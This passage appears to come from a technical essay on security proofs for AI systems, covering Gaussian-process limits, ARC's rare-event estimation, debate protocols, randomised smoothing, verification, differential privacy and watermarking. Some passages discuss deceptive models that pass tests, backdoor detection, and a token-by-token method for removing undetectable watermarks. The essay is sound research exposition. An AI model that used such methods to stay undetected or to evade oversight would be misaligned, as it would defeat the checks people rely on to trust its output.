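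Not every proof needs a random oracle. In the lattice-based proof by Bogdanov and colleagues, the reduction doesn't answer any queries, so it doesn't need to see them or choose the answers. The network's answers don't have to look random either. Only the weights of the first layer have to be random, and the designer can make them so.

The argument does hold for proofs that have to simulate or reprogram the learned component. Suppose a camera maker wants signatures on photographs to remain valid after compression, so it uses full-domain-hash signatures and replaces H with a learned image hash whose outputs are long enough. The usual reduction has to set the hash of each message itself, but training has already fixed the hash of every photograph, so the reduction cannot sign anything and the proof fails. If the learned hash is as weak as NeuralHash, the scheme fails too, because a forger can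 alter another picture until its hash matches that of a signed photograph, then reuse that photograph's signature.

The camera maker could instead compute the learned hash first, then sign it with any secure signature scheme. Rogaway's theorem about signing hashed messages then applies, because its reduction only has to compute the hash, not choose it. Every forgery either breaks the signature scheme or yields two photographs with the same learned hash. The security game would have to permit such a match between a photograph and its own compressed copy, since the hash is designed to produce one. With this change, the reduction is valid for any learned hash, including NeuralHash, but the scheme protects the camera's users only if nobody can find two visibly different photographs with the same hash.

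## Could another idealisation take the random oracle's place?

A different ideal object might describe a trained network better than a random oracle does. To be useful in a security proof, it should pass three tests:

- **Precision.** It has an exact definition, so people can prove theorems about it.
- **Checkability.** People can compare a real network with it and find out where the two differ.
- **Remote failures.** The cases in which it is known to mislead look unlike the cases that users care about.

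The random oracle is a fairly good idealisation for full-domain-hash signatures. Its definition is exact, anyone can test a hash function's outputs for bias, and the best-known counterexamples involve systems built quite differently. Researchers have studied three other idealisations that could apply to AI systems. Two simplify the network, and the third simplifies the people who judge its output.

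### Infinitely wide networks

Take a network with one hidden layer of N neurons and draw all its weights independently at random. Its output for an input x is

φ(x) = (w₁h₁(x) + … + w_N h_N(x)) / √N,

where hᵢ(x) is the value of the i-th neuron and wᵢ is its output weight. The N terms are independent and have the same distribution. By the central limit theorem, φ(x) therefore approaches a normal distribution as N grows, and the outputs for any finite list of inputs approach a joint normal distribution. A random function with this property is called a Gaussian process. The average output at each input and the covariance between outputs at each pair of inputs describe it completely.

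Radford Neal derived this limit in 1994. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017) extended it to deep networks, and *Tensor Programs I* (2019) to standard architectures in general. For convolutional networks, N is the number of channels, as *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains.

A Gaussian process, unlike a random oracle, can give similar answers to similar inputs. For one layer of ReLU neurons with normally distributed weights, the outputs for two inputs at an angle θ have correlation (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π. The correlation is 0.985 at 10 degrees and 0.32 at 90, whereas for a random oracle it would be 0 for any two different inputs.

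These correlations let us calculate predictions exactly. Suppose the outputs are scaled to a typical size of 1, and the function returns 1 on a training example. At an input 10 degrees away, its value then has mean 0.985 and standard deviation 0.17, so the chance of a negative answer is about 4 in a billion. At 90 degrees, the chance is 37 per cent. With more examples, calculating predictions means solving a system of linear equations. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019) describes the result as exact Bayesian inference in an infinitely wide network.

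A reduction could simulate a Gaussian process as it simulates a random oracle, by drawing each new answer from its distribution given the earlier answers. But it would have little freedom to choose the answers. Once the attacker knows the answer at one input, the reduction can shift the answer at an input 10 degrees away by only about 0.17 without risking detection.

The attacker's problem is also easy, so there is no robustness to prove. A typical function of this kind, like the random networks it models, changes sign after a small step in the steepest direction, and an attacker can find that direction with about one query per input dimension.

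The limit also doesn't match a developer's situation. It describes how the output for a fixed input varies over random weights, while a developer has one set of weights and wants to know how the network behaves on many inputs. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) call this distinction critical in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*.

Training widens the gap because finite networks learn new features. In the infinite limit with the usual scaling, gradient descent hardly changes how the hidden neurons respond to inputs, so the network learns like a linear model with fixed features. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that activations are close to Gaussian in a random network, but that specific deviations can become much more important in a trained one. The Gaussian process is precise and easy to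 check, but it fails the third test because it misleads about the trained networks people use.

### Unrelated until somebody shows a connection

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from a rule that mathematicians often use informally. If they have estimates for the probabilities of A and B but know nothing about how the two are related, they estimate the probability of both as P(A) × P(B), and revise the estimate if someone finds a connection.

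Their main example is twin primes, pairs of primes x and x + 2. There are 78,498 primes below a million, so a random number in that range is prime with probability 0.0785. If x and x + 2 were unrelated, both would be prime with probability 0.0785², which predicts about 6,162 pairs. But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Accounting for divisibility by 3, 5 and larger primes lowers the estimate, multiplying it by about 0.66. With both corrections, the prediction is 8,136 pairs, and the true number is 8,169.

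The same rule predicts 6,162 pairs of primes x and x + 1. There is only one, 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. The rule also assigns probability 1 to the false claim that there are infinitely many such pairs. Nothing in the calculation indicates that this estimate is worse than the one for twin primes until somebody notices that x or x + 1 must be even.

For a hash function, the presumption of independence gives the same answers as a random oracle. Christiano and colleagues ask whether any 256-bit input to SHA-256 produces an output of 256 zeros. Treating the output bits as independent coin tosses gives a probability of 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, the same as for a random oracle. Both idealisations assume by default that there is no structure. A proof with a random oracle keeps that assumption throughout, but anyone using the presumption of independence can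 revise it, which suits networks better because training creates structure.

The idealisation proposed by Christiano and colleagues is less precisely defined than the random oracle. It is a program that takes a quantity and a list of arguments about it and returns a best guess. They list six properties the program should have, including that its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates of the terms, and that irrelevant arguments should not change its estimate. They know of no program with all six properties, and two of the properties are informal. They also expect that a valid argument will sometimes make an estimate worse.

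The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) shows why such estimates would be useful for safety. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. A developer could estimate this roughly with about three million tests, but would need around 10¹⁸ to expect to see a catastrophe.

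Suppose, in the same example, that one input in a billion contains a trigger that makes all three conditions true. Catastrophes would then be a billion times as frequent as estimated, but each condition would hold only 0.1 per cent more often, a difference far too small for three million tests to reveal.

### Does every coincidence have an explanation?

Correcting the estimate requires someone to point out the structure it omitted. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. In 2025, Eric Neyman made a version of this precise in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

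His conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which rearrange the set of all strings of 3n bits. A circuit counts as special if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, there are 2²⁰ inputs ending in ten zeros. A random rearrangement sends each of them to an output ending in ten zeros with probability 1/1,024, so we expect about 1,024 such cases. The probability of none is about e^(−1024), or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Yet some circuits are special for an obvious reason, such as a circuit that flips every bit and so turns the final zeros into ones.

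The computational no-coincidence conjecture states that there is an efficient checker which reads a circuit and a short explanation, accepts every special circuit when given a suitable explanation, and rejects 99 per cent of random circuits whatever the explanation.

An explanation that the checker accepts need not prove that a circuit is special. Consider circuits that leave the first n bits alone and thoroughly scramble the other 2n. About 37 per cent of them are special. The checker has to accept those, so it will probably have to accept this structure as an explanation, even though most circuits with it are not special. If the checker had to reject every circuit that is not special, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Most complexity theorists doubt this equality, which would mean that every logical formula with no solution has a short, quickly checkable proof that it has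 none.

An obvious objection is that some coincidences have no reason. Hilton, who works at the Center, replies that the principle allows for a normal amount of luck. There are 1,024 possibilities that take 10 bits to specify, so if each has a 1 per cent probability, about ten will happen by chance. Only coincidences beyond that number need an explanation.

The Center cares about the conjecture because a trained network's accuracy would be an outrageous coincidence if its weights were random. If the conjecture is false, the Center may lose faith that networks can be explained in this sense. Even if it is true, it guarantees only that explanations exist and gives no way to find them.

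### What the Center has built so far

In 2025 the Center set itself a more concrete goal, the matching sampling principle. For any network, there should be a short explanation of its structure that lets an estimator predict the network's average output at least as accurately as random testing with the same computation. The estimator must be "mechanistic", which means roughly that it never assumes untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose the default estimate for a network is 0, and the estimator tries 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets an output of 1 every time. Without an explanation, it should give an average of 100/2ⁿ, while ordinary sampling would give 1. The requirement is this strict because a deceptive model might behave well on every test. The Center admits it has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

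Wu and colleagues achieved the goal for wide networks with random weights. Their algorithm starts from the distribution of the inputs and, without running the network, calculates the neurons' means and covariances layer by layer, along with higher-order cumulants, which measure how groups of neurons vary together. It mostly ignores cumulants above a chosen order. This turns the presumption that untracked connections do not matter into a definite approximation, and Wu and colleagues prove a bound on its average error for networks with polynomial activation functions.

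In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the algorithm sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It did especially well on rare outputs. With computation equal to 5,695 test runs, sampling is useless for events much rarer than 1 in 5,695, but the algorithm's typical error stayed below 30 per cent for events a hundred times rarer than that. With eight hidden layers, though, its most detailed version did worse than sampling. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes related methods for other random problems, such as counting the solutions of random 3-SAT formulas.

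None of this yet covers trained networks. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that the Center does not fully understand any non-trivial problem in which an estimator has to use structure pointed out to it, and that continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag". Obfuscated weights could defeat any analysis of the finished network, so the Center plans to record structure as it forms during training. This requires access to an honest record of training.

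The presumption of independence does poorly on the third test because it fails when a network contains a connection that nobody has noticed, such as a hidden backdoor. The Center's work is still valuable, because an estimate for events too rare to test would be much better than none.

### Human judgement as an oracle

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems through debate. Two systems argue for opposite answers, and a person who could not have solved the problem alone decides which one won. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) models human judgement as an oracle O, a function that takes a question and returns yes or no. The proof never has to calculate O, so it avoids the problem that no program can recognise every harmful output.

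Suppose a procedure with access to O reaches its answer in T steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that there is a debate in which the honest side always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps, and the judge answers a fixed number of questions, however large T is. One debater writes out the whole procedure, the other picks out a single step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. In one of their examples, an AI system reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. If its opponent objects to the exclusion of one study, people have to assess only that study.

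Real people do not always agree, so a second theorem lets O answer at random, with a fixed probability of "yes" for each question. It requires that if none of these probabilities changes by more than δ, the probability of the final answer changes by at most Kδ. The number of judgements then grows with K² instead of staying fixed. Even with K = 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million judgements of the disputed step, although a version checked by computer uses different constants.

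The theorems assume that the debaters can predict human judgement very accurately on any question, and can write out an argument that people could in principle check from beginning to end. They show that an honest strategy wins, but not that training will find it. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate needs two equally able systems, one of them truthful, and that this may be unrealistic.

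### When neither debater can find the flaw

Writing out every step takes a lot of work, so debaters would prefer to split a claim into parts and examine only the disputed ones. A dishonest debater can then hide a flaw where nobody can find it. Suppose x is the product of two large secret primes, and the dishonest debater claims that x is prime. It divides the numbers between 1 and x into intervals and claims that no interval contains a factor of x. A quick test shows that x is not prime, so the honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but finding it requires factoring x.

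*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the second debater's job. A prover splits the claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives each one a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim and earns a reward only if it correctly predicts whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. If one of q subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, the estimator can give each a 1/q probability of being false, and the prover gains very little.

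The theorem requires an honest prover's argument to be stable, meaning that if each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the combined answer is wrong with probability at most ρε. An argument that needs all four of its subclaims has ρ = 4. An honest prover that can answer every subclaim then receives an average reward of at least R = 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels of splitting. For any prover that answers correctly with probability p, some estimator keeps the prover's average reward to at most pR + η. Only the first guarantee requires stability, so an honest prover may lose with a correct but unstable argument, but a dishonest prover gains nothing by making its argument unstable.

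The designer can make η as small as they like, but the theorem's bound on the estimator's calls to the prover grows as η shrinks. With ρ = 4 and three levels, R is 1/256, so η should be well below that. If η is a tenth of R and each claim has four parts, the bound is about 10¹² calls for every bit of the question, multiplied by an unspecified constant. This bound is loose, like those in many cryptographic proofs. The proof does not show how to build the estimator, because its construction uses the true answers, so it does not meet Rogaway's standard, which requires an explicit procedure.

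The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because its definition of stability used the wrong kind of probability. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and fixed the mistake, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

### If the judge is systematically wrong

In all these theorems, the correct answer is whatever the procedure returns when it queries O. If people consistently make the same mistake, that mistake becomes part of O, and the debater who argues for the mistaken answer counts as honest under the theorem.

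Asking more people helps only against independent errors. Suppose 101 people vote on each question, and each person is right with probability 0.7. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about one question in 77,000. But if a misleading argument makes each of them wrong with probability 0.7, the majority is right only that rarely.

Such errors are likely on the questions for which debate would be most useful. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that alignment research contains many tasks without clear criteria, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work that seemed to show simple oversight methods working. They found that the human judges probably did well partly because they knew things the models did not, an advantage that shrinks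 as models improve.

Chen and colleagues can tolerate a limited number of wrong answers. They use a single prover and assume that the result stays the same if at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. The prover records every question and answer, commits to the record with a hash tree, and proves that the record leads to the claimed result. The verifier then checks a small random sample of entries against O. If ε is 1 per cent and more than 1 per cent of the entries are false, 459 checks will find a false one at least 99 per cent of the time, even if the record has a million entries.

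This protects against a lying prover, and against human errors that affect few enough answers. It does not help if people are wrong about a larger share of the questions, because the false entries then agree with O and pass every check. Developers can measure how consistent people's answers are, but they need an independent way of finding the truth to detect a shared error. The judgement oracle is precise and partly checkable, but it is likely to fail on the hard questions that people most want AI systems to answer.

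### A reduction or only an estimate

Of the three idealisations, only the judgement oracle supports a reduction in the cryptographic sense. In the protocol by Chen and colleagues, a prover that changes its record after committing to it has to produce a collision in the hash function. The proof works because it makes no assumption about how the network behaves. It treats the network as the adversary, which may be any efficient algorithm, and idealises the human judge instead. But the theorem covers only the answers that pass through the protocol, not what the same network does elsewhere.

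The Gaussian process and the presumption of independence both describe the network itself, and they support only estimates. The Gaussian process gives exact probabilities for infinitely wide random networks, and the presumption of independence gives a best guess based on the structure found so far. An attacker who makes a network fail far more often than such an estimate predicts has shown that the estimate left something out, but has not solved any problem people believe to be hard.

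## Which guarantees need no hard problem?

The one-time pad is secure against an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power, so its proof needs no unproved assumption. Some guarantees about trained models also need none, because they limit what any attacker can achieve, however long it computes and even if it has the weights. Randomised smoothing and formal verification limit how much a change to the input can alter a model's answer. Differential privacy limits what an attacker can learn from a model about any one training record.

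### A vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier f into a new classifier g. To label an image x, g adds random noise to many copies of x and returns the label that f gives those copies most often. The noise in each pixel value is drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

The method works because the noisy copies of nearby inputs overlap heavily, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains. If σ is 0.5 and two images are a straight-line distance of 0.1 apart, their distributions of noisy copies overlap by 92 per cent. Therefore, whatever f is, it must give each label to similar shares of the two sets of copies.

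Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how large a change g can withstand. Let p_A be the probability that f gives a noisy copy of x the most common label, A, and let p_B be the probability of the runner-up. No change to x shorter than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter g's answer. Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the two inverse values are 2.33 and −2.33, so R is 1.16.

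The proof works by finding the worst possible f. Suppose there are two classes and the attacker moves x a distance d in some direction. Among all classifiers that answer A on 99 per cent of the noisy copies of x, the one whose probability of answering A falls most has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. After the move, that probability is Φ(2.33 − d/σ). With σ = 0.5, it is 0.63 at d = 1, so A still wins the vote, and it falls to one half at d = 1.16. Every other classifier that meets the 99 per cent condition does at least as well. Nobody can prove a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone, because this classifier fails beyond R.

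For a neural network, the defender has to estimate p_A by sampling. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and 100,000 more to find a lower limit for its probability, accepting a 0.1 per cent chance of certifying a radius that is too large. Sampling also caps the radius, because even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower limit on p_A is only 0.99993. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius therefore cannot exceed about 1.9. Inside the radius, an attacker can still move the image to where the vote is nearly tied, and a server that samples fewer copies will then often abstain.

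### What certified robustness costs

A radius of 1.16 is small. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, it allows every value to change by about three quarters of a brightness level, on the usual scale of 256, or 1,000 of the values to change by about 9 levels each. The noise is about 170 times as large as the largest change it protects against, so f has to recognise badly degraded pictures, which lowers its accuracy.

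The usual large-scale benchmark is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and certifies to at least that radius.

| Method | Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, 2019 | 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| Smoothing, 2019 | 1 | 37% | 57% |
| Smoothing, 2025 | 0.5 | 74% | 79% |
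| Smoothing, 2025 | 1 | 64% | 79% |
| Smoothing, 2025 | 3 | 29% | 68% |
| Network that cannot stretch distances, 2026 | 0.14 | 41% | 57% |
| Network that cannot stretch distances, 2026 | 1 | 22% | 41% |

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues report the 2025 results in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. They use an image-generating network to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it, and they train the classifier on the cases where this cleaning misleads it most. They tested only 100 ImageNet photographs, so each figure could easily be off by several points.

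Large radii need strong noise, which lowers accuracy at small radii, so no single noise level suits every image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second model to set the noise level for each image. An attacker might then try to change the noise level instead of the label, so the method also smooths the second model and certifies only the smaller of the two radii. On ImageNet, the relative improvement over earlier methods was 9 to 17 per cent at radii from 0.5 to 1.5.

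Smoothing is also slow. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying the 50,000 ImageNet test images takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, and proposes training another network to predict the result.

The last two rows of the table need no sampling. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built networks with up to two billion parameters in which no layer can increase the distance between two points. If such a network has a single output, whose sign gives the class, and the output for x is 0.8, no change to x shorter than 0.8 can reverse the sign. The guarantee is exact, and computing it takes one run of the network. For an ordinary network, the same argument usually guarantees only a very small radius. If each of 20 layers can double distances, the radius shrinks by a factor of about a million. Restricting the layers reduces accuracy, however, and at radius 1 the certified accuracy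 is about a third of what smoothing achieves.

### Checking every input

Formal verification checks whether every input in a stated region gives an acceptable output. For example, the region might be all images that differ from a given image by at most two brightness levels in each pixel, and an output might be acceptable if "stop sign" keeps the highest score. If the check succeeds, the guarantee covers the whole region, with no sampling error.

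An exact verifier can check a ReLU network case by case. Each case fixes which neurons pass their input on and which output zero. This makes the network linear, so linear programming can find a violation or show that there is none in that case. If 50 neurons can do either within the region, there may be 2⁵⁰ cases, or about 10¹⁵. Good verifiers skip most of them, but Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that no exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 neurons, and that even the networks that could be verified needed training that limited what they could learn.

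Faster verifiers calculate a range for each neuron, layer by layer, and sometimes fail to certify a network that is safe. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and a network adds ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). Each term can be as large as 1, so a verifier that treats them separately calculates an upper bound of 2 for the sum. The true maximum is 1, because at least one term is always zero.

The exact problem is co-NP-complete. A single bad input proves that the network fails, but no efficient algorithm settles every case unless P equals NP. Wurm (2026) shows why in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*. Any 3-SAT formula with m constraints can be quickly converted into a ReLU network that takes a value for each variable and outputs the number of satisfied constraints. Fractional inputs never give a higher output than the same inputs rounded to 0 or 1. Verifying that the output always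 stays below m therefore means proving that the formula has no solution. This classification does not rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so the refutation of that hypothesis in October 2026 does not affect it.

Several other security properties are equally hard. One is monotonicity, for example that a higher income never lowers a credit score. Another is non-interference, meaning a private part of the input never affects the output. Existing verifiers can check both without modification.

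Finding backdoors is harder still, because checking whether even one candidate trigger works on all inputs in a region is a verification problem. Wurm proves that, for triggers made from a fixed set of values, deciding whether such a trigger exists is one level higher than verification in the standard hierarchy of complexity classes. A polynomial number of calls to a robustness verifier cannot solve this problem in general unless the hierarchy collapses, which most complexity theorists consider unlikely.

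The problem changes again if the weights are uncertain, as they may be after a memory fault or on analog hardware. A network without activation functions is linear and easy to verify when its weights are fixed. If the weights can vary, the verifier must handle products of unknowns, and the problem is at least as hard as solving systems of polynomial equations over the real numbers. Rounding also matters, as the attack on the protected AES network showed. Wurm cites a result that, for some specifications, verifying a network in the arithmetic computers actually use is PSPACE-complete, and PSPACE contains co-NP.

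All these results concern the worst case, so a particular network may still be easy to check. The hardness is a problem only for the defender, since an attacker may find a bad input by luck.

### Hiding one record

According to Cohen and colleagues, the mathematics in the first proof for randomised smoothing came from differential privacy. Both methods use noise to limit the effect of a change, which in differential privacy is a change to one record in the training data.

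A training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in one record and any set E of possible models,

P(model from the first dataset is in E) ≤ e^ε × P(model from the second dataset is in E) + δ.

Developers usually achieve (ε, δ)-differential privacy by limiting each record's influence on every training step and adding noise. Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger protection.

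Suppose an attacker has the model and wants to know whether it was trained on a certain record or on a substitute. Let t be the rate at which the attacker correctly says "yes", and u the rate at which it wrongly says "yes". If δ is 0, the definition gives t ≤ e^ε × u, and likewise 1 − u ≤ e^ε × (1 − t) for the answer "no". Together, these limit t − u to at most (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). For ε = 1 the limit is 0.46, which the attacker reaches with t = 0.73 and u = 0.27. At this ε, an attacker who keeps u to 1 per cent can identify at most 2.7 per cent of the records that were used in training. For ε = 8 the limit on t − u is 0.999, so the guarantee gives almost no protection.

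Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022) give the general limit on t − u as (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1) in *SoK*, a survey of privacy games for machine learning. They call t − u the advantage, and it equals twice the amount by which the probability of a correct guess exceeds 1/2.

### A reduction that ends in a theorem

This limit applies to a game in which the attacker chooses the whole dataset and both candidate records. In a more realistic game, called membership inference, the challenger draws all the data at random, trains on either z₀ or z₁ along with the other records, and gives the attacker the model and z₀. The attacker has to say whether z₀ was in the training set. Salem and colleagues turn any successful attacker A in this game into an attacker in the first:

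1. Draw n − 1 records and two candidates, z₀ and z₁, from the population, and submit them as the chosen data.
2. Receive a model that the challenger has trained on the n − 1 records and one of the candidates.
3. Give the model and z₀ to A, and repeat A's answer.

A receives exactly what it would receive in its own game, so both attackers have the same advantage. If training is differentially private with ε = 1 and δ = 0, that advantage is at most 0.46. The argument has the same form as the stream-cipher proof, but it relies on a proved limit instead of an assumption about a generator. The limit holds however long A runs.

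Such reductions can be loose. Suppose an attacker knows most of a training record and tries to infer a missing attribute, such as a diagnosis. Any limit on membership inference carries over to this attack without loss. A limit on attribute inference also carries over to membership inference, but it becomes weaker by a factor equal to the number of possible values of the attribute. With 100 possible diagnoses, limiting the attacker's advantage in guessing the diagnosis to 0.01 only limits the membership advantage to 1, which guarantees nothing.

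Some pairs of games have no general reduction between them. Salem and colleagues prove that differential privacy does not always hide properties of the population the data came from, such as whether 30 or 60 per cent of a hospital's patients are women. Datasets from two such populations differ in many records, and the definition of differential privacy limits only the effect of a single record.

### Can a model keep secrets and still learn?

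Villa and colleagues claim that this kind of secrecy fundamentally conflicts with usefulness. Their example is a classifier for cats and dogs trained on n labelled photographs. They swap the labels one photograph at a time, until every cat is labelled "dog" and every dog is labelled "cat". If no attacker can detect a single swap with probability more than 1/2 + a, each swap can change the model's behaviour only slightly. But after all n swaps, a useful model has to give the opposite answers. They conclude that the model's accuracy is at most 1/2 + n × a.

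The proof is sound, but it rules out much less than the claim suggests. In cryptography, a might be 2⁻⁴⁰, and a classifier trained on 50,000 photographs would then be no better than a coin toss. With differential privacy at ε = 1, a can be as large as 0.23. The upper limit on accuracy is then about 11,500, which excludes nothing because accuracy can't exceed 1. For 50,000 photographs, the theorem restricts accuracy only if a is below 0.00001.

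At ordinary values of ε, a model can still learn what many records have in common. Suppose a hospital publishes how many of its 50,000 patients smoke, after adding Laplace noise with an average size of 1. One patient can change the true count by at most 1, which changes the probability of any published number by a factor of at most e, so ε is 1. The published count still gives the share of smokers to within a few thousandths of a percentage point.

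Villa and colleagues are right about facts that appear in only one record. A model trained without a certain ten-digit phone number produces it by chance with probability 10⁻¹⁰. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, training on one record that contains the number can raise this to at most 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. Each further record multiplies the limit by e, and with 24 records it exceeds 1, so it no longer prevents the model from learning the number. A private model can therefore learn to recognise cats, but a private assistant will lose some of the rare facts it should know. For the same reason, a person with many records in the dataset gets much less protection than a person with one.

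### Compared with a reduction

| Guarantee | Attacker | What it covers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | Unlimited | Changes to an input shorter than R | Accuracy, and thousands of runs per input |
| Formal verification | Unlimited | Every input in a stated region | Checking time, or a restricted network that is less accurate |
| Differential privacy | Unlimited, and may know all the other records | The influence of one training record | Noise in training, and rare facts |
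| Reduction to a hard problem | Efficient algorithms only | Any win in the security game | An unproved assumption, and a model or input built around it |

The first three guarantees hold even if somebody solves the hard problem. But no guarantee against attackers with unlimited computing power can extend beyond the nearest bad input. Only computational robustness, which assumes that attackers have limited computing power, can extend further, as in the construction with signed inputs.

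Some guarantees called "provable" cover much less. In *PROSAC*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2024) test a model on a sample of inputs against one named attack, under every setting in a fixed list. They can then conclude, with a chosen level of confidence, that this attack succeeds on less than a given share of all inputs. This is useful for comparing models, but the theorem doesn't cover different attacks.

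None of these methods guarantees honesty. Smoothing shows that an answer stays the same when the input changes slightly, but a wrong answer can have as large a radius as a right one. The certified accuracies above measure correctness only because the test images are labeled. A verifier needs a condition it can calculate from the network's inputs and outputs, and nobody has one for honesty. Differential privacy limits what a model learns from any single record, so the model may still learn a falsehood that thousands of records repeat.

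## Can the proof be about the system around the model?

A language model depends on other software to draw its words at random, run it on a server and carry out actions based on its output. A designer can prove things about this software without knowing how the model behaves. Watermarks put a hidden mark into the random draws, proofs of correct computation show which model ran, and information-flow rules limit what an AI agent can do with data. In all three, the model may be almost any function with the right kind of input and output.

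### A mark in the random draws

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a sampler uses these probabilities to pick a token at random. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) keeps these probabilities but replaces the sampler's random numbers with values of a pseudorandom function F, which look random to anyone without the key k.

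They write each token as a string of bits, about 17 for GPT-4, and sample one bit at a time. If the next bit has a 70 per cent chance of being 1, an ordinary sampler draws a number u between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if u is at most 0.7. The marked version does this:

1. Sample the beginning of the response with truly random numbers, until the model's chance of producing exactly this opening is 2^(−λ) or less. Call the opening r.
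2. For each later position j, compute u = F_k(r, j).
3. Output 1 if u is at most the model's probability of a 1, and 0 otherwise.

Someone with the key can recompute u for every bit without the prompt or the model, by trying each point where the opening could have ended. The detector scores a bit as ln(1/u) if it is 1 and ln(1/(1 − u)) if it is 0. The average score is 1 in text written without the key. It is higher in marked text, because a 1 is more likely where u is small, and it reaches 1.69 for bits that were equally likely to be 0 or 1.

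The proof that nobody without the key can notice the mark closely resembles the one for the stream cipher. Suppose a distinguisher D can tell the marked model from the original with advantage ε. The reduction has access to an unknown function, which is either F with a random key or a truly random function:

1. Run the language model on each prompt that D submits.
2. Sample the responses by the marking method, with the unknown function in place of F_k.
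3. Repeat D's final verdict.

If the unknown function is F, D sees the marked model. If the function is truly random, every response with a new opening gets fresh random numbers, so it has exactly the same distribution as an ordinary response. D can then detect a difference only if an opening repeats, and with λ = 128 and 2⁴⁰ responses, the chance of that is at most about 2⁻⁴⁹. The reduction therefore distinguishes F from a random function with advantage at least ε − 2⁻⁴⁹, so if F is pseudorandom, ε must be tiny.

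This needs only one-way functions. The random function appears inside the proof, but D never gets direct access to it, so a keyed function can replace it without the doubts that surround a public random oracle. The theorem also covers quality, because any efficient test that could measure a loss of quality caused by the mark would be a distinguisher.

Christ and colleagues prove that an adversary with unlimited time can detect any such mark by trying all the keys. They also prove that no undetectable scheme can mark answers that involve too little randomness. If a model always gives the same answer to a question, an adversary could detect any change to that answer.

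The guarantee of detection is much weaker in practice than the guarantee of secrecy, because it requires a response of L bits to contain about 5.8λ√L bits of randomness. If each token contributes three bits (an assumption made here for illustration), λ = 128 requires a response of about a million tokens. If the designer keeps λ = 128 for the opening but replaces 128 with 10 in the detection threshold, about 1,000 tokens are enough. The same proof then shows that false alarms occur in fewer than 1 in 250,000 texts of that length, as long as the detector ignores stretches shorter than 100 bits.

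### Marks that survive editing

Christ and colleagues prove that a second version of their mark survives cutting if one unbroken passage with enough randomness remains. But a user can remove the mark by asking for an emoji after every word and then deleting the emojis, which changes the text that the detector needs intact. Translating or paraphrasing the response can also remove the mark.

A user who can specify how a response begins can remove any undetectable watermark. The user asks for the first token, then asks for a response that begins with that token, keeps only the next token, and repeats. Each token must follow almost the original probabilities, since otherwise repeated queries would expose the watermark. The assembled text therefore has almost the same distribution as unmarked text. At 2023 GPT-4 prices, this raised the cost of 8,000 tokens from $0.48 to about $960.

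Later schemes withstand more editing by using pseudorandom codes, which Christ and Gunn introduced in 2024. These are error-correcting codes whose codewords look random to anyone without the key. The sampler uses a codeword in place of its random numbers, and the detector recovers a damaged copy of it from the text. Insertions and deletions are harder to handle than substitutions, because adding one word at the start shifts everything after it, so a check that uses fixed positions compares the wrong bits.

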